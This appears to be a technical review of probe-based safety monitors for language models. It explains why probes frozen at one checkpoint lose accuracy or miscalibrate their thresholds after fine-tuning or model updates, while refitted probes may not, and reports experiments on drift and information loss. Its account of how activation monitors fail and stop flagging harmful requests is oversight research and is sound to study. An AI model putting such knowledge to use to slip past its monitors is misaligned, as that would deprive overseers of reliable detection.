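# Fresh and Frozen Probes: Measuring Whether Information Persists as a Neural Network Changes

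## What probes measure, and two ways to use them on a changing network

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of an input from a neural network's internal activity. Researchers use probes to find out what a network represents. Safety teams use them to monitor language models, because a probe can flag a harmful request while the model is still processing it, with almost no extra computation. But developers train networks further, adapt them to new tasks and replace them with new versions, and any of these changes can alter the activity the probe uses.

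To test whether a piece of information survived such a change, researchers can apply the old probe to the changed network or fit a new probe to it. The two probes often give different results, and knowing exactly what a probe measures helps explain why.

### Activations, layers and checkpoints

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer reads from a running total called the residual stream and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the stream, which does no computing itself, as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all previous layers.

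An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer and one position for a given input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, writes the residual-stream activations at one layer as a d × T matrix, where d is the length of each vector (the model's hidden size) and T is the number of tokens in the input. Each column is the activation at one token.

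The layers' computations depend on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a saved copy of those weights at one point in training. Checkpoints of the same model normally have the same number of layers and the same hidden size, so a researcher can give the same sentence to an early and a late checkpoint and compare the activations at, say, layer 12. The later checkpoint may come from the original training run or from fine-tuning, which is further training for a narrower purpose. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, adds a small low-rank update to the weights.

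### A probe for harmful requests

Suppose we want a probe to detect whether a request is harmful. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built a large set of request pairs for this purpose. In one pair, the harmful request is for a printer that "turns out passable twenty pound notes at home". The harmless request is nearly identical, but has "stage money" in place of "twenty pound".

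The probe works as follows. The researcher runs the request through the model and records the activation h at the last token, at some chosen layer. The last token is a natural place to look because a standard language model processes text from left to right, so only there has it had access to the whole request. The probe multiplies each number in h by a weight of its own, adds up the products and adds a constant:

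score = w · h + b

A high score means "harmful". Wu and Wei's last-token probe for a model with 7 billion weights has 3,584 weights, one for each number in the activation. The probe is linear because it only multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it.

The researcher finds w and b from labelled examples, usually with logistic regression. This method turns each score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, named these classifiers "probes" and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They also noted that fitting a linear probe is a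 convex problem, so the fit cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. We can therefore reasonably speak of the best linear probe for a given set of activations.

### Held-out testing and AUC

A linear probe's score on its own training examples means very little, because a probe with more weights than examples can almost always separate them perfectly, even if the labels are random. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted harmful-request probes with thousands of weights using up to 1,000 prompts, with 70% (at most 700) for training and 30% for testing. Only held-out prompts, which are not used to fit the probe, can show that it has found something general. Duan also removed exact duplicates and kept prompts from a shared template on the same side of the split, because a near-copy of a training prompt doesn't test whether the probe generalizes.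 A property is linearly decodable if a linear probe can recover it from activations on held-out data.

Probes are usually judged by their AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. (*Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a review of medical testing, gives the same definition for diseased and healthy people.) For example, if three harmful requests score 2.1, 0.9 and 0.3, and three harmless ones score 0.6, −0.4 and −1.2, there are nine ways to pair a harmful request with a harmless one. The harmful request scores higher in every pair except 0.3 against 0.6, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Duan's harmful-request probes had a median AUC of about 0.95 on the models they were fitted to. An AUC far below 0.5 means the probe ranks examples backwards,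 and flipping the sign of its scores would make it a good one.

AUC measures how well a probe ranks inputs, regardless of any threshold. If we add 5 to all six scores above, the AUC is still 8/9, but a monitor that flags every request scoring above 1 now flags all of them. Shire and Kim (2026) found this problem in practice in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They set thresholds so that probes would flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying models with updated versions. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC changed by at most 0.0058 in their 18 main comparisons. A stable AUC is therefore evidence that the information is still there and that the probe still ranks inputs well, but it is poor evidence that a deployed monitor still behaves as its owner intended.

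### Freezing and refitting

A frozen probe is one that a researcher fits at one checkpoint and applies unchanged at others. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a checkpoint, a layer and a token position. Run the labelled training prompts through the checkpoint and fit w and b to the activations.
2. Score the held-out prompts with this probe. The resulting AUC is the baseline.
3. Run the same held-out prompts through a later checkpoint and record the activations at the same layer and position.
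4. Score those activations with the old w and b, and compare the AUC with the baseline.

Duan followed this procedure and set some cut-offs in advance. A probe needed a baseline of at least 0.75 to count, since a probe that never worked has no performance to lose. A fall of 0.05 or more was classed as a "big drop".

For a fresh probe, the researcher also runs the labelled training prompts through the later checkpoint and fits a new w and b to the new activations before scoring the held-out prompts. The prompts, layer and fitting method should stay the same, or a change in AUC could come from any of them. The extra work is mostly labelling. A team that kept its old prompts can reuse them with their labels if the labels describe the requests, such as whether each is harmful, but it has to label the new checkpoint's behaviour from scratch if they describe what the model did, such as whether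 it refused.

A company that already has a monitor in place needs to know whether it still works, which a frozen probe can test. For someone studying what training does to a network, it matters more whether a probe of this kind can still read the property at all, and testing that requires a fresh probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) makes the same distinction between freezing a probe and refitting it.

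If A(w) is the AUC that a probe w achieves at the later checkpoint, then the frozen reading is A(w_old) and the fresh reading is A(w_new). The fresh reading estimates the highest AUC that any linear probe could reach at that checkpoint. The old probe is also linear, so A(w_old) can't exceed that maximum, but it can fall far below it. A frozen probe is stale if it has a lower AUC than a fresh one because the representation has changed.

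An old probe can fail even when the network has lost no information. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, with harmful requests near (1, 0) and harmless ones near (−1, 0). The fitted probe has w = (1, 0). If further training rotates the activations by 90 degrees, harmful requests lie near (0, 1) and harmless ones near (0, −1). The old probe then gives every request a score close to zero, and its AUC falls to about 0.5, while a fresh probe with w = (0, 1) separates the requests perfectly. Elhage and colleagues point out that such a rotation, applied to the whole residual stream and every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

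A third option, the realigned probe, uses a fitted map to convert the new activations back into the old coordinates, then applies the frozen probe. Fitting the map requires paired activations (those of both checkpoints on the same inputs) but no labels.

### What the readings permit together

The frozen and fresh readings are most useful side by side. In the table below, "low" means close to chance.

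| Frozen probe | Fresh probe | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The property is still linearly decodable, and the old probe still ranks inputs well. Its threshold needs a separate check. |
| Low | High | Drift without loss. The property is still linearly decodable, but the old probe is stale. |
| Low | Low | Information loss for this class of probe, at this layer and position, if the fresh probe had enough labels. |
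| High | Low | The property is still linearly decodable. Something went wrong with the fresh fit. |

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports both outcomes in which the frozen probe fails. In one case, drift, old probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training, although the content remained fully recoverable. In the other, a different training objective pushed activations towards reconstructions of themselves, and freshly retrained probes lost accuracy too. Frozen probes alone could not have distinguished these cases.

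Information loss here means that no probe of the stated class can recover the property, even after refitting. A linear probe can therefore fail even when the information is still present. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with an image classifier, ResNet-50. A layer cannot contain more information about the image than the layer before it, which is its only source. Yet the error of their linear probes fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured. All the information was in the raw pixels, but in a form that a linear probe could not use. Similarly, when a fresh linear probe fails at a later checkpoint, the information may have changed form, and a more flexible probe might still find it.

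Too few labels can produce the same low reading. Wu and Wei measured how a probe that reads every layer gets better at telling true statements from false ones as labels accumulate. The probe needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best possible performance on a model with half a billion weights, but only 240 on a model with 72 billion. With a million labels, the probe on the small model reached an AUC of about 0.82. On their fitted curve, 700 labels would give roughly 0.53, which would look like an absence of information. A low fresh reading is therefore weak evidence that information is missing until the researcher has shown that more labels would not raise it.

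A frozen probe can score high where a fresh one scores low, even though the fresh fit could have produced the same probe. Jayabahu found this in a language model playing a game in which it had to tell a secret bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. Jayabahu fitted probes for the true bit using only ally conversations and tested them on rival conversations. For one wording of the instructions, a probe fitted to that wording had an AUC of 0.080, while a probe frozen from another wording scored 0.986 on the same trials. Both were perfect on held-out ally conversations. The network's weights stayed the same and only the prompt varied, so the difference came from fitting the probes, not from training the network. In ally conversations, the true bit always matches the answer the game calls for, so the labels don't determine which of the two a new probe picks up. When a probe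 is refitted to a changed network, a change in its score can therefore come from the probe as well as the network.

Frozen probes can also mislead. In another of Jayabahu's tests, a frozen probe fell to 0.282 on a version of the game where the model had to infer the bit, while a refitted probe reached 1.000. Jayabahu advises reporting both readings before treating a difference as a change in the representation, which seems right.

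Real results also tend to fall between high and low, and then the conclusion can depend on which probe is used. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on code, which rewards successful programs. Accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.4% with the frozen probe and to 79.2% with the refitted one, so the frozen probe's drop was about twice as large. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that these figures do not support counting the refitted probe's 7-point drop as loss and the other 8 points of the frozen probe's drop as drift.

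The word "drift" comes from neuroscience, where probes are called decoders. Representational drift is change over time in how a brain or a network encodes the same inputs, whether or not any information is lost. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* traces the idea to recordings by Driscoll and colleagues from mice running a maze they had already mastered. In *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020) reanalysed those recordings and found that decoders fitted on one day got worse as the gap to the test day grew, while new decoders fitted for each day could still read the animal's position.

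## Theory: what moves, what is lost and what an old probe can see

In the mouse recordings, old decoders get worse while new ones still work, and the same pattern turns up in language models. Some linear algebra is enough to explain how this can happen and why the old probe's good scores are stronger evidence than its bad ones.

### Changes that a refit can undo

Suppose further training changes every activation at some layer by the same affine map:

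h′ = Ah + t

Here h is the old activation, h′ is the new activation on the same input, A is a square matrix that can rotate, stretch or shear, and t is a fixed shift. If A is invertible, the old activation is h = A⁻¹(h′ − t). Putting this into the old probe's score gives

w · h + b = (A⁻ᵀw) · h′ + b − (A⁻ᵀw) · t

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. The right-hand side is a linear probe on the new activations, with weights w′ = A⁻ᵀw and constant b′ = b − w′ · t. It gives every input exactly the score that the old probe gave before the change, so its AUC is the same too. The argument also runs backwards, from any probe on h′ to a probe on h. The best linear probe is therefore exactly as good after the change as before it.

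The frozen probe still uses w where it would need w′. Suppose the activations are (x, y) and only x carries the property, so w = (1, 0). If training adds the second number to the first, the new activations are (x + y, y). The frozen probe now outputs x + y, and if y varies a lot, that variation obscures x. But w′ = (1, −1) gives (x + y) − y = x, so the network has lost no information about the property.

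In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) build a theory of probing on this argument. If f is a probe and g is an invertible affine change of coordinates, then f∘g⁻¹ (undo the change, then apply f) is the matching probe in the new coordinates. They argue that a family of probes should contain f∘g⁻¹ whenever it contains f, since otherwise a property could seem to vanish only because the coordinates changed. Linear and quadratic probes meet this condition, and Lee and Kondor proved that the only finite-dimensional families that meet it are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. A quadratic probe restricted to 50 terms fails the condition, and when they changed the coordinates but kept the same 50 terms, its R² fell to −18.3, far worse than always guessing the average.

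Real training doesn't have to produce an affine map, but there is a good reason to expect one at the last layer. A language model computes its output scores by multiplying the final activation γ(x) by a readout matrix Λ. If two models give the same output scores on every input, then Λ∗γ∗(x) = Λγ(x). Lee and Kondor assume that both readout matrices have full column rank and that the activations span the whole space. Full column rank means that Λ∗ has a left inverse L, so γ∗(x) = LΛγ(x). This map is linear, and the two assumptions together make it invertible. Allowing constants in the readout adds a shift. So if further training leaves a model's output scores exactly as they were, no linearly decodable property can disappear from its last layer. Lee and Kondor also proved an approximate version for models that nearly agree. They point out that middle layers have no such guarantee, and most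 of the probes discussed here read those layers.

### Changes that no refit can undo

If A is not invertible, it collapses at least one direction, so activations that differ only along that direction become identical. Suppose A turns (x, y) into (0, y), and y is independent of the property. Every linear probe on the new activations then has an AUC of 0.5, however many labels the researcher collects.

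A collapse only harms properties that depend on the collapsed direction. An old probe w has an exact counterpart w′ on the new activations if Aᵀw′ = w, which is possible exactly when w is perpendicular to every direction that A collapses. If A had turned (x, y) into (x, 0) instead, even the frozen probe would have kept working.

Dingeto's experiments, described above, include both kinds of change. In the drift case, an affine map restored the old probes to their original performance in all nine tests, as expected if the change was close to an invertible affine map. In the collapse case, training shrank all the variation in the activations that their reconstructions could not capture.

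In practice, the two kinds of change can be hard to tell apart. If A divides x by 1,000, it is still invertible, and a probe with a weight 1,000 times larger recovers x perfectly in exact arithmetic. But rounding errors may now be larger than the signal. Most fitting methods also include regularisation, a penalty on large weights, which would discourage the weights the new probe needs. A rotation doesn't cause this problem because it leaves the length of w unchanged, but a strong stretch or squeeze can make a fresh probe look worse even though no information has been lost mathematically. Researchers often rescale each number in the activation to a standard spread before fitting, as Shire did and as Kim and Tsatsos (2026) did in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. This corrects squeezes of single coordinates, but not squeezes along a direction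 that mixes many of them.

### Information in principle and information a probe can use

Information theory has a stricter notion of loss. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much X reduces the uncertainty about Y for an observer with unlimited computing power. According to the data-processing inequality, no function t can increase it:

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

By the data processing inequality, a layer can't hold more information about the prompt than the layer before it. The inequality gives no such bound between checkpoints, because the later checkpoint computes its activations from the prompt, not from the earlier checkpoint's activations. The later checkpoint may therefore hold more information or less.

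For language models, loss in this strict sense almost never happens. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that a standard decoder-only transformer with random initial weights almost surely gives different prompts different final activations at the last token, and that training preserves this. The weights for which two given prompts collide, meaning they produce the same activation, form a set of zero volume, so random initialization almost surely avoids them. Training preserves this because a step of gradient descent can't squeeze a region of positive volume into a set with none. The researchers also found no collisions across billions of comparisons in six language models. The result has exceptions, such as a model built with identical vectors for two tokens, and the proof doesn't cover quantization, which rounds numbers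 to fewer bits.

So if the wording of a request settles whether it is harmful, the answer is in principle recoverable from the final activation at every checkpoint. This is why the definition of information loss given earlier names a class of probes. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the standard way to make the idea precise. Let V be a family of predictors, such as all linear probes fitted by logistic regression. They define

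H_V(Y | X) = the lowest expected value of −log f[x](y) for any f in V

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

where f[x](y) is the probability that the predictor f gives to the correct label y after reading x, and ∅ means that it reads nothing. The V-information I_V is the improvement that X allows. With equally common labels, a predictor that reads nothing has a loss of 1 bit. If the best linear probe gets this down to 0.2 bits, the activations hold 0.8 bits of V-information about the label. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information.

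Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase through computation. In Xu and colleagues' example of encrypted text, the ciphertext determines the message, so a computationally unlimited observer learns as much from either. A practical language classifier, however, learns almost nothing from the ciphertext and a great deal from the decrypted text. As *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, this doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because processing only makes existing information easier to use.

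Further training can likewise put information into a form that a linear probe can't use. Lee and Kondor tested an extreme case. They placed two numbers a and b, each +1 or −1, in a 64-dimensional space and asked whether a = b. A linear probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.501, which is chance, and a quadratic probe had 1.000. If a network stored the answer along a single direction and training replaced that direction with a and b, a fresh linear probe would drop to chance even though a and b still fully determined the answer. This would count as information loss for linear probes but not for quadratic ones. An invertible affine change, by contrast, doesn't change the V-information of unregularised linear probes, because every probe has a counterpart after the change that gives identical scores.

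A wrong answer from the model doesn't prove that information was lost either. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a counterexample. Let the correct answer Z be 0 or 1, and let the model's output scores for the two answers be 0 and Z − 2. The second score is always lower, so the model always answers 0. But the second score is −2 when Z is 0 and −1 when Z is 1, so the correct answer can always be recovered from the scores.

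### Why a good old score is stronger evidence than a bad one

We have already seen that a frozen linear probe can't beat the best fresh one, because it is itself a linear probe on the new activations. The same is true after realignment by an affine map. Duan writes the realigned probe as h(Aφ(x)), meaning the old probe applied to mapped activations. In the notation used here, if the map is Mh′ + m, the score is

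w · (Mh′ + m) + b = (Mᵀw) · h′ + (w · m + b)

which is again a single linear probe on h′. If A* is the highest AUC that any linear probe can reach on the new activations, then

A(frozen) ≤ A* and A(realigned) ≤ A*

A frozen probe with an AUC of 0.95 on held-out data therefore shows that the property is linearly decodable at about that level or better, and nobody needs to fit a new probe to establish it. An AUC of 0.5 only shows that this one probe fails. A* could be anything from 0.5 to 1. (An AUC far below 0.5 would again be proof of decodability.)

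For the bound to hold, the researcher must not have used the test labels to choose the probe or the map, because doing so could inflate the score. The map must also be affine. If a neural network does the realigning, the map and probe together are no longer linear and could recover a property that no linear probe can.

A* is the ceiling for all linear probes, and a real fresh probe can fall short of it and even score below the old one. The usual reason is too few labels. Xu and colleagues proved that, with N labelled examples, the estimated V-information is within

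4R + 2B√(2 log(1/δ) / N)

of the true value, with probability at least 1 − 2δ. B limits how large the log loss can get, and R measures how easily the family of probes can fit random labels. R usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as well, so halving the bound takes about four times as many labels. Lee and Kondor found a case where an old probe had the advantage. They carried probes for toxicity and sentiment from one language model to others using unlabelled prompts, and the carried probes matched or beat new ones trained on 500 labels from the new model.

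Differences between training and test data can also make an old probe outscore a new one. Tsatsos trained probes on 450 prompts from the XSTest collection and tested them on another collection, OR-Bench. On one instruction-tuned model, the new probe had an AUC of 0.735 and the old one about 0.763. Even with unlimited data, a probe fitted by logistic regression need not have the highest possible AUC, because logistic regression minimises log loss rather than maximising AUC. The best estimate of decodability is therefore the higher of the two held-out scores.

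### Rotation and shift in numbers

How much worse an old probe performs depends on how the activations move. Suppose the activations for harmful and harmless requests form two Gaussian clouds with standard deviation 1 in every direction, centred at +1.5 and −1.5 on one axis. The probe's weight vector w has length 1 and points along that axis, and the probe flags every request that scores above 0.

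The distance between the two average scores, divided by the spread of the scores, is the separation d′ (read "d-prime"), which here is 3. Tsatsos derives the AUC from it. Draw one harmful and one harmless request at random and subtract the harmless score from the harmful one. If the scores have spread σ, the difference is Gaussian with mean d′σ and spread σ√2, because the variances of independent scores add up. The AUC is the chance that the difference is positive:

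AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. For d′ = 3, this gives Φ(2.12) = 0.983.

Now let training rotate both clouds by an angle θ away from w. The centres are still 3 apart, but only 3 cos θ of that distance lies along w. The clouds are round, so the spread along w is still 1. The frozen probe therefore keeps a share cos θ of the separation:

AUC(frozen) = Φ(d′ cos θ / √2)

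A fresh probe rotates with the clouds and keeps all of it. The table gives these results and those for the case where training shifts both clouds along w without changing the angle.

| Change | Frozen AUC | Fresh AUC | Harmful requests flagged at old threshold | Harmless requests flagged at old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 0.983 | 93% | 7% |
| Rotation by 30° | 0.967 | 0.983 | 90% | 10% |
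| Rotation by 60° | 0.856 | 0.983 | 77% | 23% |
| Rotation by 90° | 0.500 | 0.983 | 50% | 50% |
| Shift by −3 | 0.983 | 0.983 | 7% | under 0.001% |
| Shift by +3 | 0.983 | 0.983 | over 99.999% | 93% |

A 30-degree rotation reduces the separation by 13% but AUC by only 0.016, because AUC changes slowly with separation when it is near 1. Large rotations reduce AUC much more. In a space with 3,584 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has an absolute value of about 0.017, so after a completely random rotation the frozen probe's AUC would be within about 0.01 or 0.02 of 0.5.

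A shift, by contrast, leaves the AUC unchanged, as when we added 5 to every score earlier. *proxymate* (2026) proves that any transformation that preserves the order of the scores preserves the AUC. But a shift of −3 cuts the share of harmful requests flagged from 93% to 7%, which makes the monitor useless at its old threshold. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a shift of this kind, in which harmful examples moved across a frozen probe's boundary while the two classes stayed separable.

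Strict thresholds are especially sensitive. If a monitor flags 1% of harmless requests and their scores are Gaussian, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. Raising all scores by one standard deviation leaves it only 1.33 above, and the monitor flags 9% of them. Shire and Kim tested whether changes in mean and spread are enough to explain what happens in real updates. They took each harmless prompt's old score s and replaced it with

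μ₁ + (s − μ₀) σ₁/σ₀

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those after it. In 90.5% of 63 tests, this predicted the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5. Many of those rates had barely moved, which makes the test easier. Among the 22 that had clearly moved, the figure was 77.3%. Failures can go in either direction. When they replaced Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 with v0.2, the share of harmful prompts flagged fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while the AUC only went from 0.978 to 0.973.

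### Where the cosine formula breaks down

The cosine formula assumes that both classes are Gaussian, with the same spread in every direction and in both classes. Real activations break these assumptions, most obviously the assumption of equal spread in every direction, because a few coordinates of the residual stream often have far larger values than the rest. Tsatsos therefore calls the formula a reference point rather than a model of the data.

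For clouds of any shape, a linear probe's separation is

d′ = w · Δ / √(wᵀΣw)

where Δ is the difference between the class means and Σ is the covariance matrix within each class (assumed equal for both). The numerator is the distance between the classes along w, and the denominator is the spread along w. A rotation can change both.

Suppose the clouds in the example have a standard deviation of 10 along a second axis unrelated to harmfulness. Rotating them by 10 degrees towards that axis brings some of this large spread into the old probe's score. The spread along w doubles from 1 to 2.0, d′ falls from 3 to 1.48, and the AUC drops to 0.852, which is about as bad as a 60-degree rotation of round clouds. If the standard deviation along the second axis is instead 0.1, a 30-degree rotation shrinks the distance between the clouds and their spread along w by almost the same factor. The old probe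 then keeps 99.8% of its separation, whereas the cosine formula predicts 87%. In both cases, a fresh probe has an AUC of 0.983, the same as before the rotation.

The angle alone is therefore a poor guide to whether an old probe still works, and Tsatsos found the same in released models. In four models trained on a stronger model's outputs, old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, while the formula predicts 82% to 86%. The difference is tentative because there were only four models, and in a second group of four, old probes kept sometimes more and sometimes less than predicted.

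### How an old probe can overstate what was retained

A high frozen AUC shows that a linear probe can still predict the labels on the test data. It doesn't prove the network still represents the intended concept, because the probe may rely on a correlate. For example, suppose one coordinate reflects a request's intent and another reflects alarming vocabulary. In the labelled data the two always go together, and each coordinate has class means at ±1.5 with independent unit noise. A fitted probe weights both equally and has an AUC of 0.999. If training then replaces the intent coordinate with unit noise, the frozen probe still scores 0.933 through vocabulary alone. A fresh probe wouldn't reveal the loss either, because it would ignore the noise and score 0.983. Detecting the loss requires test prompts in which vocabulary is unrelated to intent, where both probes would score 0.5.

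This is a realistic worry for safety probes. Even before any change of model, Tsatsos's original probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of prompts that sound harmful but are labeled benign in the OR-Bench benchmark.

An old probe also cannot detect movement perpendicular to w. In a model with 3,584 numbers per activation, one probe reads a single direction. Lee and Kondor call the rest the probe-invisible subspace, and even their set of 11 probes leaves nearly all of the space invisible. The network could lose the distinction between fraud and violence without affecting a probe that only separates harmful requests from harmless ones. It could also learn a second, better way to encode harmfulness, and the frozen AUC would stay flat while a fresh one rose. A stable frozen score is therefore weak evidence that the representation has been stable.

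Raised scores can also mislead, mainly when someone looks only at positive examples. After the shift of +3 in the table, the old probe flags practically every harmful request, and their average score triples from 1.5 to 4.5. The network does not represent harm more strongly, since the classes are exactly as far apart as before. The probe also flags 93% of harmless requests. In the extreme case, a network gives all requests the same activation, at a point where the old probe's score is high. The probe then catches 100% of harmful requests although no information about harmfulness remains. The AUC, which counts ties as half, is 0.5.

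### Why a late probe can make information seem to emerge late

Researchers sometimes fit a probe to the finished model and apply it to earlier checkpoints, to find out when the model learned something. The cosine formula shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the two classes have a separation of 3 at every checkpoint, but the direction that separates them turns steadily by 90 degrees during the period studied. The final probe then gives these readings:

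| Share of the period completed | Angle to the final direction | AUC of the final probe | AUC of a fresh probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 0.500 | 0.983 |
| 1/3 | 60° | 0.856 | 0.983 |
| 2/3 | 30° | 0.967 | 0.983 |
| 1 | 0° | 0.983 | 0.983 |

The third column looks like a model gradually learning the property, although the property was equally decodable throughout. A probe fitted at the start would give the same numbers in reverse order, which would look like the model forgetting it.

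If the direction wanders at random, the false emergence looks more sudden, because the average cosine between the current and final directions decays exponentially as one goes back in time. If it falls by a factor of e for every tenth of the period, the final probe would have an AUC of about 0.51 halfway through, 0.61 with a fifth of the period left, 0.78 with a tenth left, and 0.983 at the end. Most of the apparent learning would happen in the last fifth.

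Fitting a fresh probe at every checkpoint removes this artefact. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) did so at 19 checkpoints of two small language models in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. They caution that nobody has independently validated the assumption that changes in a probe's accuracy reflect when a model acquires a concept. For each concept, they also measured how strongly the training loss depended on the directions their probes used. This dependence reached its first clear peak before the steepest rise in decodability in 11 of 12 tasks for one model and 9 of 12 for the other. Even the accuracy of fresh probes may therefore lag behind the process that produces it.

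### Why representations move when behaviour doesn't

Networks have more weights than they need for any given behaviour, so many settings of the weights produce the same outputs. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) analyses the simplest case, a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity. For an input x, the hidden activation is h = Ux and the output is Wh = WUx. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing U with Q⁻¹U and W with WQ leaves the output unchanged, because WQQ⁻¹U = WU. But the hidden activation becomes Q⁻¹h. W changes to compensate, but a frozen probe on the hidden layer stays fixed, so its predictions can change. If training also penalises large weights, as it did in that paper, only a Q that rotates or reflects the activations keeps the loss the same.

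Redundancy makes drift possible, and noise in training can drive it. Stochastic gradient descent computes each update from a small random sample of the data, so the update differs a little from the one the full dataset would give. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov studied a network that had already learned its task as it continued training on single examples from the same data. Later updates correct noise that raises the loss, but they don't correct noise that moves the weights along the set of equally good solutions. The weights therefore take a random walk along that set, which appears in the hidden layer as a slow rotation of the representations. They also found that representations of inputs the network encounters more often drift more slowly. If this holds for language models, probes for rare kinds of input would lose accuracy sooner than probes for common ones.

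Much of this noise can come from parts of the input that the task doesn't need. Pashakhanloo, in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025), studied several small networks that had learned to keep some directions of their input and ignore the rest. In one of them, a single layer trained with a method called Oja's rule, the update after learning is

ΔW = η W x∥ x⊥ᵀ

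where η is the learning rate, x∥ is the part of the input that matters for the task and x⊥ is the part that doesn't. The update is zero if either part is missing. When both are present, the irrelevant part disturbs the weights that encode the relevant part, even though the network has learned to keep it out of the output. With n inputs, m outputs and a small variance λ in each irrelevant direction, the rate of drift is approximately

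η³λ²(m − 1)(n − m) / 8

Doubling the learning rate makes drift eight times faster, and doubling the irrelevant variance makes it four times faster. The rate also grows with n − m, the number of irrelevant directions.

These formulas come from small, mostly linear networks that keep training on data they have already learned. Fine-tuning a language model is different because new data push the weights in a consistent direction and usually change behaviour too. The theory shows that an old probe can lose accuracy without a new task, a change in behaviour or a loss of information. It can't show how much of the drift in a large model is harmless rotation.

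## Controlled experiments where the network's true content is known

The theory does not determine how much of an old probe's decline is harmless movement and how much is loss. This is hard to measure in a large language model because nobody has a full list of what the activations should contain. Researchers have therefore built small experiments using data they generate themselves, so they know which facts each input contains. They can then withhold some facts from later training to see what happens to them.

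### Stories with five known facts

Dingeto trained 8-layer transformers from scratch on 120,000 short stories generated from one template. Each story has five slots that a program fills at random: a name (20 options), a place (12), an object (12), an activity (8) and an ending (8). The probes read a 256-number activation from the fourth layer at a fixed sentence, after the name, place and object have appeared but before the activity and ending. The name appears again later, so a network has to retain it past this point to predict the text well, but it doesn't need the place or object again. The activation can't contain the activity or ending, so a probe that seemed to read either would point to a mistake in the experiment.

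Dingeto then continued the training and applied the old probes to later checkpoints. This is the drift case described earlier. In all three runs, each with its own random seed (the number that sets the starting weights and other random choices), the old probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps, although the facts remained recoverable. Probes moved between networks trained from different seeds failed about as badly, in all six pairings.

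The decline may have been fast partly because the networks had had little training. The story networks that Dingeto trained with extra output heads had 3,000 training steps in total, so 1,500 steps may be a large part of such a network's training. A finished language model could change much less in the same number of steps. The extra training was also the same kind as before, so it kept rewarding the network for carrying the name. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the facts would persist through training that didn't reward the network for carrying them.

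### Two cases of real loss

Dingeto's paper is mainly about tools that translate an activation into a sentence and then reconstruct the activation from that sentence. The first loss of information is the collapse described earlier, in which an added term in the network's training loss pulled each activation towards its own reconstruction. Fresh probes lost accuracy at every strength of the term that Dingeto tried. The network's perplexity, which measures how well it predicts text, didn't change, so the collapse would not have shown up in the usual training curves. Dingeto concludes that the information is gone, but because the probes were linear, it is safer to say that the facts are no longer linearly decodable.

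The other loss occurred in Pythia-160M, a public language model with 160 million weights. Dingeto first trained it further with auxiliary heads, which are linear classifiers attached to a middle layer. Their errors count towards the training loss, so training keeps the chosen content linearly readable. That content was whether each of 64 frequent words had occurred in the recent text, and which of them stood eight tokens back. Dingeto then removed the heads and fine-tuned the network on web text for 2,000 steps, fitting fresh probes along the way. A control network had the same training without the heads.

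| Steps without heads | Word present, AUC | Control | Which word, accuracy | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.983 | 0.768 | 0.991 | 0.115 |
| 250 | 0.827 | 0.769 | 0.320 | 0.151 |
| 1,000 | 0.806 | 0.771 | 0.180 | 0.118 |
| 2,000 | 0.789 | 0.770 | 0.169 | 0.136 |

The AUC columns cover one of two groups of words, and the other group behaved the same way. Nearly three quarters of the advantage over the control disappeared in the first 250 steps. Words that had never had a head stayed at about 0.80 throughout, so the loss was specific to the content the heads had supported.

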